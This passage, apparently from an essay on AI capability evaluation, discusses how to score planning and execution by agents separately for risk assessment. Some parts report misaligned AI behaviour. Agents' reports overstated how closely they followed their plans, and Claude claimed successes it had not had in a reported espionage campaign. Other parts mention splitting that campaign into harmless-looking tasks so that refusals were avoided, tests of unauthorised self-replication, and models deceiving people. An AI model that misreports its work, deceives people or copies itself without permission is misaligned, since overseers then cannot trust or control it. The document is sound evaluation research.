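Whether planning or execution limits performance also depends on the field. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried all 16 planner-executor pairings of four models in five fields and found that planning was the limit in some fields and execution in others. They compared each mixed pair with the score they could get for the same money by dividing tasks between the two models, with each model doing both jobs on its share. For example, if one model scores 40% alone at $1 a task and another scores 60% at $3, giving each half the tasks would average 50% at $2 a task, so a mixed pair that costs $2 has to beat 50%.

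On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheap model MiniMax-M2.7 beat this standard by 44 points. When the two models swapped roles, they fell 8 points short of it, and Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points short. On questions about financial documents, the choice of pair made almost no difference.

These figures mix performance with price, so they are not interaction terms. The executor typically cost six times as much per task as the planner, so a pair with a cheap executor does not have to perform as well to come out ahead. Still, in four of the five fields, the best model for a role was not the best model for the task as a whole.

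### Scoring a plan by how much it helps

A planner's score depends on who carries out the plan. A strong executor may succeed with a useless plan, and the planner would then get credit it didn't earn. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, dealt with this when they trained a planner called EAGLET. They ran two executors, each with and without the plan. Both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but one had extra training on the tasks. For each executor, the plan earned

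1.2^(n − m)

if it raised the executor's score, and nothing otherwise. Here n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan and m the number it took with it. If an executor fails after 15 steps on its own and succeeds after 12 with the plan, the plan earns 1.2³, or about 1.7. The planner's reward was the sum for the two executors, so a plan earned most if it helped both of them.

The trained planner then wrote plans for other models on simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Scores are out of 100.

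| Executor | Without the plan | With the plan | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 19.9 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 6.7 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 3.6 | 23% |

The plans raised the weakest executor's score by more than five times as many points as they raised the score of the strongest, GPT-5. But GPT-5 had only 15.5 points left to gain, and the difference is much smaller when measured as a share of the possible gain. The size of the interaction between plans and executors therefore depends on the scale, which an assessor should choose before seeing the results.

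EAGLET is also a good example of a planner that would be a poor executor. It is a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored about 26 on the household tasks when working alone. EAGLET's plans raised GPT-4.1's score on those tasks from 75.5 to 84.0, while separate plans written by GPT-4.1 itself raised it only to 79.5.

However, EAGLET learned from plans that a stronger model had written using successful runs of similar tasks, so it had been taught which plans work, much like someone who copies the structure of an existing browser. The tasks were also short. GPT-4.1 averaged only about 13 steps per household task or science experiment.

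### Plans that agents don't follow

Crediting the planner with the result of a crossed test makes sense only if the executor followed the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested this with three models in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026). Each model chose one of four planning methods and wrote a plan, which an ordinary ReAct agent then received as advice. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps in order, allowing other actions in between.

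Usually it didn't. The share of runs that kept to the plan was 12% to 25% on software repairs, depending on the model, and 22% to 27% on household tasks. On two sets of web tasks it ranged from 28% to 68%. Longer plans fared worse. Agents on household tasks followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, and 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. (It is hard even for people to judge whether an agent followed a plan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, two people who checked 100 runs had an agreement of only 0.35, and the program agreed with them about as well.)

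Executors did much better when software made them follow the plan. On household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when the plan was only advice, and 64% of the time when a program took it through the plan one step at a time and updated the plan along the way. A language model judge rated the plans 2.84 out of 3 on average in both conditions. Trying several plans and keeping the best result had the highest success rate, 92%, although the judge rated those plans lower, at 2.53.

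Across all the methods, the correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success was never above 0.18, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to save effort by grading plans without running them. Part of the reason may be that the judge, a fairly small model, gave most plans high marks and so hardly distinguished between them. The models also showed no sign of matching the kind of planning to the task. Shuffling their choices among the tasks would have produced about the same results.

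An assessor can't rely on the agent's own account either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps in their plans. This did no obvious harm, since people were no more likely to step in afterwards. But when agents departed from their plans, their final reports tended to describe the work as closer to the plan than it was. An assessor who scored planners from these reports would credit them with work that the executor had done differently.

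### What current assessments measure

METR's time horizon comes from one agent that both plans and executes, so it corresponds to the cells of the invented table where A and B each score 20. The decomposed time horizon wouldn't separate planning from executing either, because everyone in the relay does both.

RepliBench, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. It divides this into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power. The institute's researchers chose these tasks, so a model that passes them all has shown that it can carry them out, but not that it can plan the whole task. The institute has also published tests that simulate attacks on company networks, in which the model has to decide on and carry out many steps itself. The results show how far the model got, but not whether it stopped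 because of a bad plan or a mistake in carrying out a good one.

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks mostly describe whole jobs. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a level for models that can do all the work of any team of AI researchers at Google for about the same cost. Anthropic's policy had a threshold in 2025 for models that could replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, though Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it is as useful to each OpenAI researcher as an assistant who is a mid-career research engineer. That is closer to a test of execution, because the researcher decides what the assistant works on. None of these thresholds covers planning separately.

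The tests behind the thresholds often supply much of the plan. OpenAI has used PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce the results of published AI papers. The model still has to organise the programming, but the original researchers have already chosen the question, the method and the experiments. Anthropic has asked its own staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Their answers take the model's judgement into account, but only as part of an overall opinion on whether it could do the job.

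One trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) graded plans without anyone carrying them out. People wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and experts scored them. Plans written without the model scored 25% on average, and those written with it scored 63%. The trial measures how much the model improves a person's planning, not how well the model plans alone. The scores also don't show whether the plans would work in practice.

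Researchers outside these assessments have built tests of planning alone. *Agent Planning Benchmark* contains 4,209 cases, including some with broken tools and some that no plan can solve. When its researchers used it to guide revisions to plans for 400 tasks, three models carried out the tasks better. This suggests that grading plans without carrying them out can be useful if the grading is good enough.

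*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses artificial environments with exact rules for what each action does, so a program can check every action. However, these environments are less realistic.

*AblationBench* (2025) comes closer to the planning that matters for AI research. A model reads about a new method and suggests ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of the method to see what that part contributed. With five suggestions, GPT-5.4 found about half of the ablations that the method's inventors had run. A little over a third of its suggestions matched one of theirs, though some of the others may also have been good. But choosing a few experiments for a finished method is a small decision compared with choosing the method. METR set a harder test of the same general ability when it asked models to design new evaluations, and its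 staff found none of them useful.

### Where the roles have come apart

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This suggests that the agents executed well but had poor judgement about what a convincing study needs. However, there were only two cases, and the original authors may have judged the work by how they would have done it. The agents also received their questions from people, so the experiment didn't test whether they could choose a good one, which is probably the most important planning decision in research.

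OpenAI describes its own progress using the same division. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. The announcement is therefore mainly about execution, with some planning inside each task, and gives little evidence of whether the system could run a research programme.

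Cursor, too, found that the model with special training in programming was not the best planner.

The clearest case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. People chose the targets, built the harness and approved the most important steps. They also divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had, so people still had to check its results.

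Testing whether the model could run the whole campaign alone might have given a low score and a false sense of safety. The relevant score was for a model carrying out plans made by skilled people. Dividing the campaign into tasks also made misuse harder to detect, because an executor that is given only one harmless-looking task has less reason to refuse it.

### Which score suits which risk

For misuse, the most useful score is the one a model gets when skilled people plan for it. But the margin by which that score exceeds the people's own result is a poor guide to the danger. In the invented table, people finish 70% of projects when they plan for model A and 80% when they also do the work themselves. Model A adds nothing to what such a group can achieve, but it lets a few planners do what would otherwise take a large staff. An assessor should therefore also measure how much time the people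 spend planning, because a model that needs an hour of expert help on each project is much more dangerous than one that needs a month.

Planner scores could give early warning of autonomy. Executors are easy to replace, and if B were allowed to delegate its work to A, its score would jump from 20 to 60 without any change to B itself. A model's end-to-end score may therefore stay low until shortly before it becomes able to run large projects. For this warning to be reliable, the test needs unfamiliar projects, because a model can score well on familiar ones by copying a known division of the work. Someone also has to carry out the plans, because grading them on paper may not predict how well they work.

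Risk assessments still need end-to-end tests even when they score planners and executors separately. Dong and colleagues' best pair of Gemini models scored 19 points higher than the other three pairs' results would suggest, which only a test of that pair could reveal. Testing only the plan or the separate subtasks also leaves out integration. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a third model to verify the work raised accuracy by up to 9.4% over the best pair, so a pair's score may understate what a larger group of models can do.

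A company probably doesn't need to test every cell in the table for each new model. Three cells cover most of the risk, and testing them with 30 projects each takes 90 runs instead of 270.

| Test | What it bears on | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does both jobs | Autonomy without help | 20 | 20 |
| Skilled people plan, the model executes | Misuse by a capable group | 70 | 15 |
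| The model plans for the best executor available | Autonomy with delegation | 30 | 70 |

The third score can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The best executors in the table are people, whom a model would have to hire or deceive. If another company released a model that executed just as well, B could reach 70 without people, and B's developer would have to reassess it.
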